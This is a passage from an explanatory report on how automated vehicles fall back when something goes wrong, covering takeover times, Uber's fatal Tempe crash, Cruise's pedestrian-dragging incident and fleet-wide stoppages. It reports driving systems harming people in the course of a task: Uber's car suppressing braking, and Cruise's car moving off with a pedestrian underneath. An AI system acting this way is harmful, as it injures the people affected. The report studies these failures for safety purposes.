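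Waymo filed a new recall over closed lanes on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reports that as of 30 November, Waymo had no permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways. In Wan and colleagues' terms, Waymo had excluded the ambiguous situation because its cars could not resolve it reliably.

A Level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, but this did not keep these cars out of the closed lanes. They continued at speed because nothing in the driving system treated the cones as a reason to stop or turn away. Monitoring for fault codes or missed heartbeats would not have helped either, since the June filing attributes the incursions to the system's judgement of the scene, not to broken hardware. The incidents do not give a rate of missed detections without a count of the closed lanes the cars avoided, but they do show that the problem persisted after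 two rounds of corrections.

### Detection without the right response

In other Waymo recalls, the car detected the danger but did not respond adequately. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane that might be impassable and slowed down, but did not always stop. Slowing down is a sensible first response to an uncertain alarm, but the car also needs a rule for stopping if it remains uncertain.

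NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for school buses, then drove on before the buses' lights stopped flashing or their stop arms retracted. Waymo updated the software in late 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

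Waymo's other recall of 19 November followed a collision in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. Tiền Phong reports that the car recognised the officer's signal and stopped, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. The software did not keep the stop instruction in force while the officer was hidden, so when the junction ahead cleared, the car set off without a signal to go and collided with another vehicle. A monitor that treats a hidden officer as possibly still signalling "stop" would hold the car until it detects a signal to go, but the car would wait too long if the officer had left. Waymo completed a software update for this fault on 6 November.

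## The human driver as the braking fallback

When a learned controller misses a stalled van, the last fallback in a car with a driver is usually for that person to brake. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, divide the driver's response into stages. The driver perceives a warning or the hazard, works out what it means, chooses a response, returns hands and feet to the controls, and then steers or brakes. Takeover time runs from the warning or hazard to the first steering or braking action.

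Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second when its driver has to take over. The driver needs 0.8 seconds to look up and notice the van, 0.9 to understand that it is not moving, 0.5 to decide to brake and 0.5 to move a foot to the pedal. The car travels 54 metres in those 2.7 seconds and another 33 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The total of 87 metres is more than twice the distance the automatic backup needed to stop in the earlier example. The next table shows what happens if the van is 60 metres away when the response begins.

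| Takeover time | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Speed on reaching the van |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 s | 20 m | 53 m | Stops 7 m short |
| 2 s | 40 m | 73 m | 12.6 m/s |
| 3 s | 60 m | 93 m | 20 m/s |
| 5 s | 100 m | 133 m | 20 m/s |

The event that starts a person's reaction time depends on their role. A Level 2 driver supervises constantly and often gets no warning, because a controller that has not detected the van cannot warn the driver about it. The driver has to notice both the van and the car's failure to slow down. A Level 3 driver responds to a takeover request while the car keeps driving. A test operator supervises a prototype as closely as a Level 2 driver should, even if the developer eventually wants the car to drive with nobody on board. Test operators are employees, though, so the company can select them, train them, limit their hours and check whether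 they are watching the road.

### How long takeovers take

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. The shortest was 0.69 seconds, when drivers braked for a conspicuous red stop sign, and the longest was 19.79 seconds, when drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

Much of the variation in response times therefore reflects how much time drivers had rather than how fast they could respond. Responses averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with low urgency. Within individual experiments, drivers given a longer time budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average. Drivers who respond slowly to a gentle request may respond faster in an emergency, but a fast emergency response does not show that they understood the traffic around them.

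Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to the driver's response, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 27 metres. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. In a handful of experiments, a sound or vibration cut the response time by 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual request to take over. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover in the same experiment, so a test that lets people practise will underestimate the delay in a real first failure. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

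These averages don't show the slow responses that matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers, caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual drivers may have taken much longer, and that collisions come from the outliers. A driver who never responds has no takeover time to include in an average. The meta-analysis found that the spread of times grew with the mean. Suppose, for illustration, that takeover times have a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long right-hand tail typical of human reactions. One driver in 20 then needs more than 4.6 seconds, and one in 100 needs more than 5.8 seconds. In 5.8 seconds, the car travels 117 metres before the driver touches the brake.

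Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Drivers on real roads have responded faster than drivers in simulators, which suggests that the average response times from simulators may be somewhat too long. But a driver who takes the wheel after three seconds may not yet be fully aware of the traffic and may miss a motorcycle in the next lane. In road tests where a hidden person drove a supposedly automated car, drivers' attention to the road ahead could take at least 15 seconds to return to its level in ordinary driving.

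### Watching the hazard without reacting

A supervising driver with eyes on the road and hands on the wheel seems to have already completed the slowest steps of taking over. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, using 106 drivers in three experiments on a track. For about 30 minutes, the drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably. Then the vehicle ahead left the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation would not avoid.

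Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duties did not prevent these crashes. According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers saw the object but expected the car to respond and did not understand that they had to act.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) examined when 76 drivers took each action on the same kind of test. Those who crashed were later at every stage, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not make them respond earlier. Trust made more difference, since only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. The numbers and set-up match those of the earlier study, which suggests that this paper analyses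 the same drivers more closely. If so, it explains the first result but does not replicate it independently.

The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found a similar delay in less extreme conditions, by day and after dark. In three events that developed into real hazards, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later under Level 2 automation than when driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted in anticipation. For example, a driver controlling the pedals may ease off when a pedestrian approaches the kerb, whereas a driver supervising the automation has to wait to see whether the car will slow down. If the supervisor waits one second for the car to react before intervening, the car travels another 20 metres at a town-road speed of 72 km/h.

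A camera or wheel sensor can confirm that a driver is looking at the road and holding the wheel, but the track and simulator experiments show that such a driver may still not be ready to brake. The experiments don't give a crash rate for ordinary driving, because the track test used a deliberately sudden hazard and simulator drivers know they are in no danger.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives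 the approach speed as 45 mph, or 20 metres per second.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | System's action |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Keeps its speed |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path | Keeps its speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path | Keeps its speed |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Keeps its speed |
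| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | Keeps its speed |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | Keeps its speed |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

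The sensors detected Herzberg when she was 107 metres away, far enough for a comfortable stop. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. It therefore kept treating her as a new object as she steadily crossed the road. Uber also had not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators regularly encountered pedestrians who did.

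Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it was worried about false alarms. It applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car made no sound to alert the operator that the pause had begun. If the collision was still avoidable afterwards, the car would brake up to its limits. If it was not, the car would only sound an alarm and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed the system to brake hard merely to reduce an impact. In Tempe, the alarm sounded when the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg.

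The car was about 22 metres away when the pause began. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed from 17 metres per second to about 8, but Uber's limit on how quickly the braking could build up would have allowed a reduction only to about 16. Removing the pause would have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed that limit.

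The Volvo's own emergency braking might have compensated if Uber had not disabled it. Volvo and Uber considered it incompatible with Uber's system because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

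Without that layer, only the operator could brake in an emergency. Phone records show she was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

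The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The 2-second figure allows for the bend before the crash site, since drivers rarely look beyond their own lane while cornering. At the start of the straight, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 22 metres with full braking, which left the operator 2.6 seconds to react. The average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' Level 2 experiments was 2.14 seconds, so an average supervisor would have stopped in time, but one who took longer than 2.6 seconds would not.

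The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of road tests. It had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. When it did, it found 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

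In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars, who sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. A tablet made the recording simple enough for the driver to do alone, which let the company run more cars. Other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB regarded the second operator as a safety layer as well as a note-taker, because a passenger can spot hazards and makes it harder for the driver to watch television.

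### Monitoring the driver

Driver monitoring checks whether the human fallback is working, as one would check any other component that might fail. A sensor in the steering wheel detects touch or small turning forces, and a camera tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver stops holding the wheel or looks away for too long, the car warns the driver, and a well-designed system slows the car if the driver ignores the warning.

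After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounded a chime when an operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. If this system had been in use that night with a three-second threshold, the last warning would have sounded three seconds before the impact. The operator would have had slightly less than two seconds to find Herzberg and start full braking, which might not have been enough. Earlier warnings would have helped more. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down for at least three seconds seven times, and repeated warnings might have ended the distraction or led a supervisor to intervene.

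A shorter threshold warns sooner but, as in obstacle detection, causes more false alarms, because drivers also glance at a mirror or the speedometer. Some drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment were already looking at the object when they crashed, so no threshold would have helped them.

Regulators have begun to set rules for supervised systems. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), which came into force in September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It requires the car to check that the driver stays engaged and to warn a driver who does not. Another approach reverses the roles, so that the person drives and automation takes over when a camera detects distraction. This keeps the driver practised and means the learned controller drives only for brief periods, but it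 must be good enough to take over without notice.

### Takeover requests under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised it to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021).

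In the regulation, a takeover request is termed a transition demand. If the system can predict the end of its operational design domain, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the event. Any film or game on the car's own screen stops when the request begins. The system keeps driving during the request and must intensify the warning within 4 seconds.

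If the driver still has not taken over, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the request started, or immediately if there is a severe fault. In the basic manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop in its lane, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres during the 10 seconds and another 50 while braking at that limit. At 130 km/h, the total is 524 metres.

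Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time. Zhang and colleagues cite one earlier review that considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. But drivers may need 15 seconds or more to recover their normal attention to the road, which is longer than the ten seconds allowed.

When a van is stalled 60 metres ahead, the driver has no time to take over. Regulation 157 therefore requires the system to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver when a collision is imminent. The driver is the fallback for continuing the journey, but the system must still avoid sudden crashes. This division suits human abilities much better than the one in Tempe, where Uber relied on its operator to handle sudden hazards.

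The driver must also be able to respond. The system has to check that someone is in the driver's seat with the belt fastened, and look for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. If it has not confirmed two signs within the past 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and after 15 seconds without a suitable reaction it must issue a takeover request. If the driver falls asleep, up to 55 seconds might therefore pass before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 2 kilometres in that time, and the system would have to drive safely throughout.

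### Controllability in ISO 26262

Engineers often need to decide in advance how much to rely on the driver to correct a fault. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, handles this through controllability, an estimate of how likely the people involved are to avoid harm. Controllability, the severity of the possible injuries and the exposure to the situation together determine the function's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. The table gives the result for a fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation.

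| Class | Drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm | Integrity level in this case |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | None required |
| C1 | At least 99% | ASIL B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | ASIL C |
| C3 | Less than 90% | ASIL D |

An optimistic estimate of the driver therefore lets the developer use a less rigorous process for the machine. The class applies to a fault in a particular situation, so it can vary even when the driver is the same. For example, suppose automated braking fails in a car travelling at 20 metres per second, and takeover times follow the illustrative distribution given earlier. If the obstacle is 60 metres away when the response begins, only about 4% of drivers stop in time by braking, which is C3. At 120 metres, 93% do (C2), and at 160 metres, 99.5% do (C1).

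Developers can support an estimate by exposing ordinary drivers to the fault on a track or in a simulator. If all n drivers in a test succeed, the success rate p that the test demonstrates with 95% confidence follows from

pⁿ = 0.05.

Twenty successes in 20 trials show a success rate of at least about 86%. The standard accepts a test of this size as support for C2, although showing 90% strictly requires 29 successes without a failure. Showing 99% requires 299, far more than the number of participants in most takeover experiments. Many of the experiments in the meta-analysis had about 20 participants, and only a few had more than 100.

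The participants must also resemble the people who will drive the car, so a company's own test drivers are poor substitutes for customers. Participants should not expect the fault, and only their first attempt should count, because people are much faster at a second takeover. The test should follow a long period of faultless automation, because that is when a real failure would occur. Victor and colleagues' experiment met several of these conditions, and 72% of the 76 drivers avoided the object. A developer could not use that result to justify C2, even allowing for chance.

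ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor or a software error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such a fault, as when a neural network works as its developers built it but mistakes a van for background. Both cases require the evidence about drivers, but a wrong judgement is often harder to control than a fault, because no component reports it and the car may continue smoothly towards the obstacle.

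### When a person can be the fallback

The best argument for a human fallback comes from test programmes. A prototype cannot become reliable without driving on real roads, and a person understands situations that its designers did not foresee. Uber's record before Tempe offers some support. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The test car struck something in only two, and in one of those the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming car and steered into a parked one. These figures do not count successful interventions, so they do not show how many crashes the operators prevented.

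Ordinary drivers also intervene successfully. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews in which users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, a supervised system, describe braking or steering when the car headed for a building or accelerated towards a moving train. One driver avoided an object in the road only because a passenger pointed it out. These accounts show that human supervision can work, but not how often it does, because people who intervened in time have the most to report.

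One objection to relying on a human driver is that people supervise automation less well as it improves. The NTSB draws on decades of research in aviation, shipping and industrial control, which found that people detect failures less reliably when failures are rare. As an invented example, suppose a prototype needs an intervention once an hour and its operator misses one in 1,000, which means one missed failure every 1,000 hours. Engineers then make the system 100 times more reliable, but the operator, who now waits 100 hours between failures, misses one in 20, which means one missed failure every 2,000 hours. A hundredfold improvement in the controller could therefore reduce dangerous failures by only half.

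Human monitors have also failed to prevent crashes in recent test fleets. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026) reports on a federal investigation of Avride, a company that operates automated taxis for Uber. Its cars had 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas from December 2025 to May 2026, all while a person was monitoring the driving system. Some cars moved into occupied lanes, failed to slow down behind other vehicles or hit stationary objects. One person reportedly suffered a minor injury. The number of crashes the monitors prevented is unknown.

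The argument for test operators holds when the company keeps them attentive and their remaining task is within human limits. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift with a break after two, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It lowered the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. An operator with an average takeover time, braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 41 metres to stop at 25 mph, compared with 87 at the original speed. A slow operator who takes 5.8 seconds to respond can still stop from 25 mph within 75 metres.

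Customers work under none of these restrictions. They may supervise alone for hours after months without a failure, and nobody replaces them when their attention drifts. A manufacturer can still rely on them when the car announces the problem and keeps driving safely for long enough that even slow responders can take over, as Regulation 157 intends. The evidence does not justify relying on them to notice an unannounced failure two seconds before a crash. Victor and colleagues advise designing automation so that it does not depend on the driver, or so that the driver unmistakably understands that it only assists. When an obstacle appears too suddenly for a person to react, an independent emergency brake has to respond instead, within the limits of speed and visibility described earlier.

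## Stopping safely with no driver on board

When a car has nobody at the wheel, its fallback must avoid the immediate collision, reach a place to stop using whatever equipment still works, and keep the car there until it can continue or a crew collects it. This stopped state is the minimal risk condition, which UN Regulation 185 calls a "mitigated risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite the word "minimal", a stop can qualify even if stopping elsewhere would have been safer.

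### Finishing the trip, pulling over or stopping in the lane

How far a car can still drive depends on what has failed. Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, sorted faults into five "degraded states" in its 2022 safety report. The list also appears in the crash investigation that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

| State | What has failed | What the car does |
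|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Something harmless that needs servicing | Works until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Part of a safety system, within tolerable limits | Finishes its trip under stricter driving limits, then returns to the depot |
| 3 | Something that puts normal driving or the fallback at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slows gradually under a secondary system and steers clear of places such as junctions |
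| 5 | The whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

In the last three states, the car parks with its hazard lights on and waits for a crew. The ranking reflects how well the car can still drive, not how dangerous the stopping place is, so a car in state 5 stops in its lane whether the street is quiet or busy.

The best place to stop also depends on how long the car will be there. Suppose that stopping in the lane carries a crash risk of 5 in a million while the car brakes, plus 20 in a million for each minute it stands in traffic. Pulling over carries a risk of 50 in a million, because the car has to cross another lane, plus 1 in a million for each minute at the kerb. After t minutes, the totals are 5 + 20t in the lane and 50 + t at the kerb, which are equal at about 2.4 minutes. A car that can move on within two minutes is therefore safer in its lane. If it must wait half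 an hour for a crew, the totals are 605 in a million in the lane and 80 at the kerb. But if the fault has also disabled the sensors on the kerb side, pulling over might carry a risk of 1,000 in a million, and staying in the lane would be safer even for the half-hour wait.

These figures are invented, but a developer has to make a similar comparison for every kind of fault. The result can change when many cars stop at once, because each car then waits longer for help.

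### The hardware behind a controlled stop

Cruise's cars continuously checked their critical hardware and software, and could switch to a backup system or begin to stop if they found a fault. A car needs working brakes, steering, electrical power and a computer to pull over, so the developer has to provide a backup for any of these that might fail.

In an ordinary car, the driver is part of the backup for braking and steering. If the electronics fail, pressing the pedal can still force fluid to the brakes, and turning the wheel still turns the tyres, though both take more effort. A driverless car needs a second electronic brake unit that can stop the car alone, and a second steering motor with its own control electronics. It needs to steer even if it only stops in its lane. At 20 metres per second, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared takes 50 metres to stop. If it travelled those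 50 metres in a straight line on a bend with a radius of 300 metres, it would end up about 4 metres to the side, in the next lane or off the road.

Duplicate brakes and motors are of little use if they share one power supply. A short circuit in a headlight could pull down the voltage for both, so the car needs two separate circuits and a switch that quickly isolates the faulty one. The backup battery for stopping the car can be small. If the computer, brakes and steering together draw 1.5 kilowatts for one minute, they use 25 watt-hours. The car must also power its hazard lights, radio link and door locks while it waits. If these draw 100 watts, a three-hour wait uses 300 watt-hours, 12 times as much as the stop.

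A common backup for the main computer is a second computer with simpler software whose only task is to stop the car. Several times a second, the main computer can compute a stop trajectory, which is a path and braking profile that end at a standstill, and send it to the second computer. If the main computer fails, the second one follows the last trajectory it stored, much as Black-Box Simplex continues with its last safe sequence of commands.

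A stored trajectory is based on the scene before the fault. The stop from 20 metres per second lasts five seconds. If a pedestrian steps into the road two seconds into the stop, the car is still moving at 12 metres per second and will travel another 18 metres under the stored plan. An independent brake trigger with its own sensor could brake the car at 8 metres per second squared and stop it within 9 metres. The second computer therefore needs at least a basic way of detecting obstacles.

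### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

In Cruise's most serious crash, the hardware worked and the stop manoeuvre itself injured someone, so duplicate hardware would not have prevented it. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to examine the car. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise, and found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

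At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car with nobody on board and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the street ahead against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The table gives the sequence of events, taken from Cruise's filing and from Koopman, who combined the timelines in the two investigations.

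| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---:|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 6.5 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
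| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its cameras while it is moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers a degraded state |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 6 metres beyond the first stop |

After a collision, the software chose how to stop based on what the car had hit and which side of the car was hit. A frontal impact with a person called for an emergency stop, after which the car would have stayed in place. The software determined the side from the object's last recorded position. The car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the laser sensors used for this, leaving only one raised leg in view, so the software placed her beside the car. It therefore chose a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane.

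The car was already in that lane. Its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and moved the car forward. It reached 7.7 mph while dragging her. Her legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. The car stopped only because her body held back one of its wheels and the monitoring system registered the difference in rotation as a malfunction. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

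Exponent and Koopman differ on the first impact. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid it, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have. But Exponent's calculation shows that the car would have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had started braking when she landed in its lane. Koopman gives more weight to that calculation and to what the car did before then. The car had gained 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be clear in time. It had tracked her and the Nissan, but its planning did not account for a possible collision between them.

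Exponent and Koopman agree much more closely about the second movement. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before moving. Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from the remote staff to move. It set off 0.05 seconds after stopping, so the staff had no chance to intervene. Waiting would have blocked one lane for a few minutes, but moving had no benefit because the car was already where it was meant to stop.

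A pull-over manoeuvre needs a correct picture of the scene, including the area under and close around the car, where sensors work worst. Engineers can prove that a stored path stays within its lane, but that does not prove that nobody is under the car. Zheng and colleagues found a similar gap across research on contingency planning, where designers usually handle physical hazards with formal guarantees but rely on testing for events whose meaning the software has to interpret. When the picture is uncertain after a collision, the safer rule is for the car to stay still until someone has checked the scene. This rule would need exceptions, such as when the car has stopped on a railway crossing.

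News of the dragging also spread slowly within Cruise. Koopman concludes that remote staff seemed to know of it almost immediately, but the first company-wide message came at 3:45 the next morning. In meetings with regulators later that day, employees tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation.

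### What remote assistance can do

A remote helper looks through the car's cameras and answers questions that the car's software cannot, such as whether a traffic light is out. The helper may also suggest a route around an obstacle, but the car checks each suggestion against its own limits. It may reject them all, a possibility that Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes on automated driving, raises in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*.

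Remote helpers are too slow to prevent a collision. Suppose the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the helper, the helper takes 2.7 seconds to react (the average takeover time in earlier experiments), and the reply takes 0.1 seconds to reach the car. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 60 metres in those 3 seconds, before it began to brake. Cruise's staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact. That was quick for a person, but the car had started moving again three seconds earlier.

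For questions that can wait, a small team can serve a large fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars together send four requests a minute, and each takes a helper one minute on average. Eight helpers can answer eight a minute. If the requests arrive independently and vary randomly in length, only 6% have to wait for a helper, and those wait 15 seconds on average, according to the standard formula for such queues (Erlang C). With waits that short, a car can reasonably stay in its lane until the answer comes.

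Smith argues that a car qualifies as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for human help. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he considers Level 3 the more accurate label, because the system still relies on a person to complete the fallback. He has proposed that SAE set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

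The car must also cope with losing the connection altogether. It could pull over as soon as the link fails, but then a network failure would stop every car in the area. Or it could keep driving and pull over only when it meets a situation it would normally refer to a helper. This causes fewer stops, but the car has no help if it then gets stuck. Connecting through several mobile networks protects against the failure of one operator, though a large power cut may disable them all.

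### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Fortune (2025), some Waymo cars stopped abruptly with their hazard lights on and failed to cross junctions, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them.

Waymo's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power outage. However, a car sometimes asks a human helper to confirm that it is safe to go, and the outage caused a surge of these requests. The backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion. Waymo does not say how many requests there were, how many helpers it had or how long the cars waited.

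The team of eight helpers could face such a backlog during a power outage. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 cars are in the dark part of the city, each reaches a dead traffic light every five minutes, and one crossing in five needs confirmation. That adds 12 requests a minute to the usual four, but the team can answer only eight a minute. After ten minutes, about 70 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a request then will wait almost nine minutes. If requests were independent, 16 or more would arrive in one minute only about once every 140 days, and the next minute would almost certainly be normal. During the outage, the excess continues every minute because the extra requests have the same cause.

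A nine-minute wait also changes where a car should stop. Using the risk figures given earlier, standing in the lane for that long carries a total risk of 185 in a million, compared with 59 for pulling over. Cars designed to wait in the lane for a quick answer would therefore be in the riskier place when the helpers are busiest. A better rule would have the car pull over once the expected wait passes a set limit, if it can still reach the kerb.

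Doubling the team to 16 would only match the arrival rate, so queues would still form. Reducing requests works better. If one crossing in 20 needed confirmation instead of one in five, total requests would fall to seven a minute, and the original eight helpers could answer them after an average wait of about 38 seconds.

Waymo chose this approach, saying it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. A software update gives the cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and further training for firefighters and police. Requiring fewer confirmations reduces delays but also removes a check, so the change is an improvement only if the cars rarely misjudge a dark junction on their own. The number of successful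 crossings supports Waymo's decision, though it includes crossings that a helper had confirmed.

During the outage, Waymo eventually suspended its service, directed its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. Smith points out that robotaxis were blocking one another. If helpers answer the oldest request first, they may help a car that still cannot move because the car in front is waiting for help. Clearing such a jam requires treating the cars as a group, and one helper's answer about a junction could then also apply to the cars arriving behind. Koopman said in a news report carried by LexisNexis that, after such a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, damage roads and bring down networks, while making it much more important to keep streets clear.

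### More than 100 stopped cars in Wuhan

The trigger in San Francisco came from outside the cars, but in Wuhan, in central China, it came from the robotaxi system itself. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports that cars from Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the technology company Baidu, had stopped in the road and could not move. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes cars standing in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing.

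Reuters (2026) attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic police officer in a video. AP attributes a similar number to the police statement, but The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026) reports that the statement did not give one. Police said that nobody was hurt and that passengers could leave the cars safely. Their preliminary finding was a "system malfunction", which could mean a fault in the cars' software or in a central service they all relied on. Baidu did not respond to a request for comment, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026).

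Each car reached a stable stop, which would be acceptable for a single breakdown on a city street, but the backup arrangements did not work when so many cars stopped at once. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed an emergency button, heard that help was coming, and finally got out alone. Another was stuck for nearly two hours. Others posted videos of their unanswered calls to customer service.

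Ten crews that each need half an hour to reach and remove a car would take five hours to clear 100 cars, which explains delays of that length. More hardware in each car might not have helped, because two computers can both fail if they run the same faulty software or wait for the same server. Cars that could pull over without the main software or the network would at least have moved out of the fast lanes. Operators can also install updates on a few cars at a time, so that a faulty version stops only those cars instead of the whole fleet.

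### Whether stopping is the cautious choice

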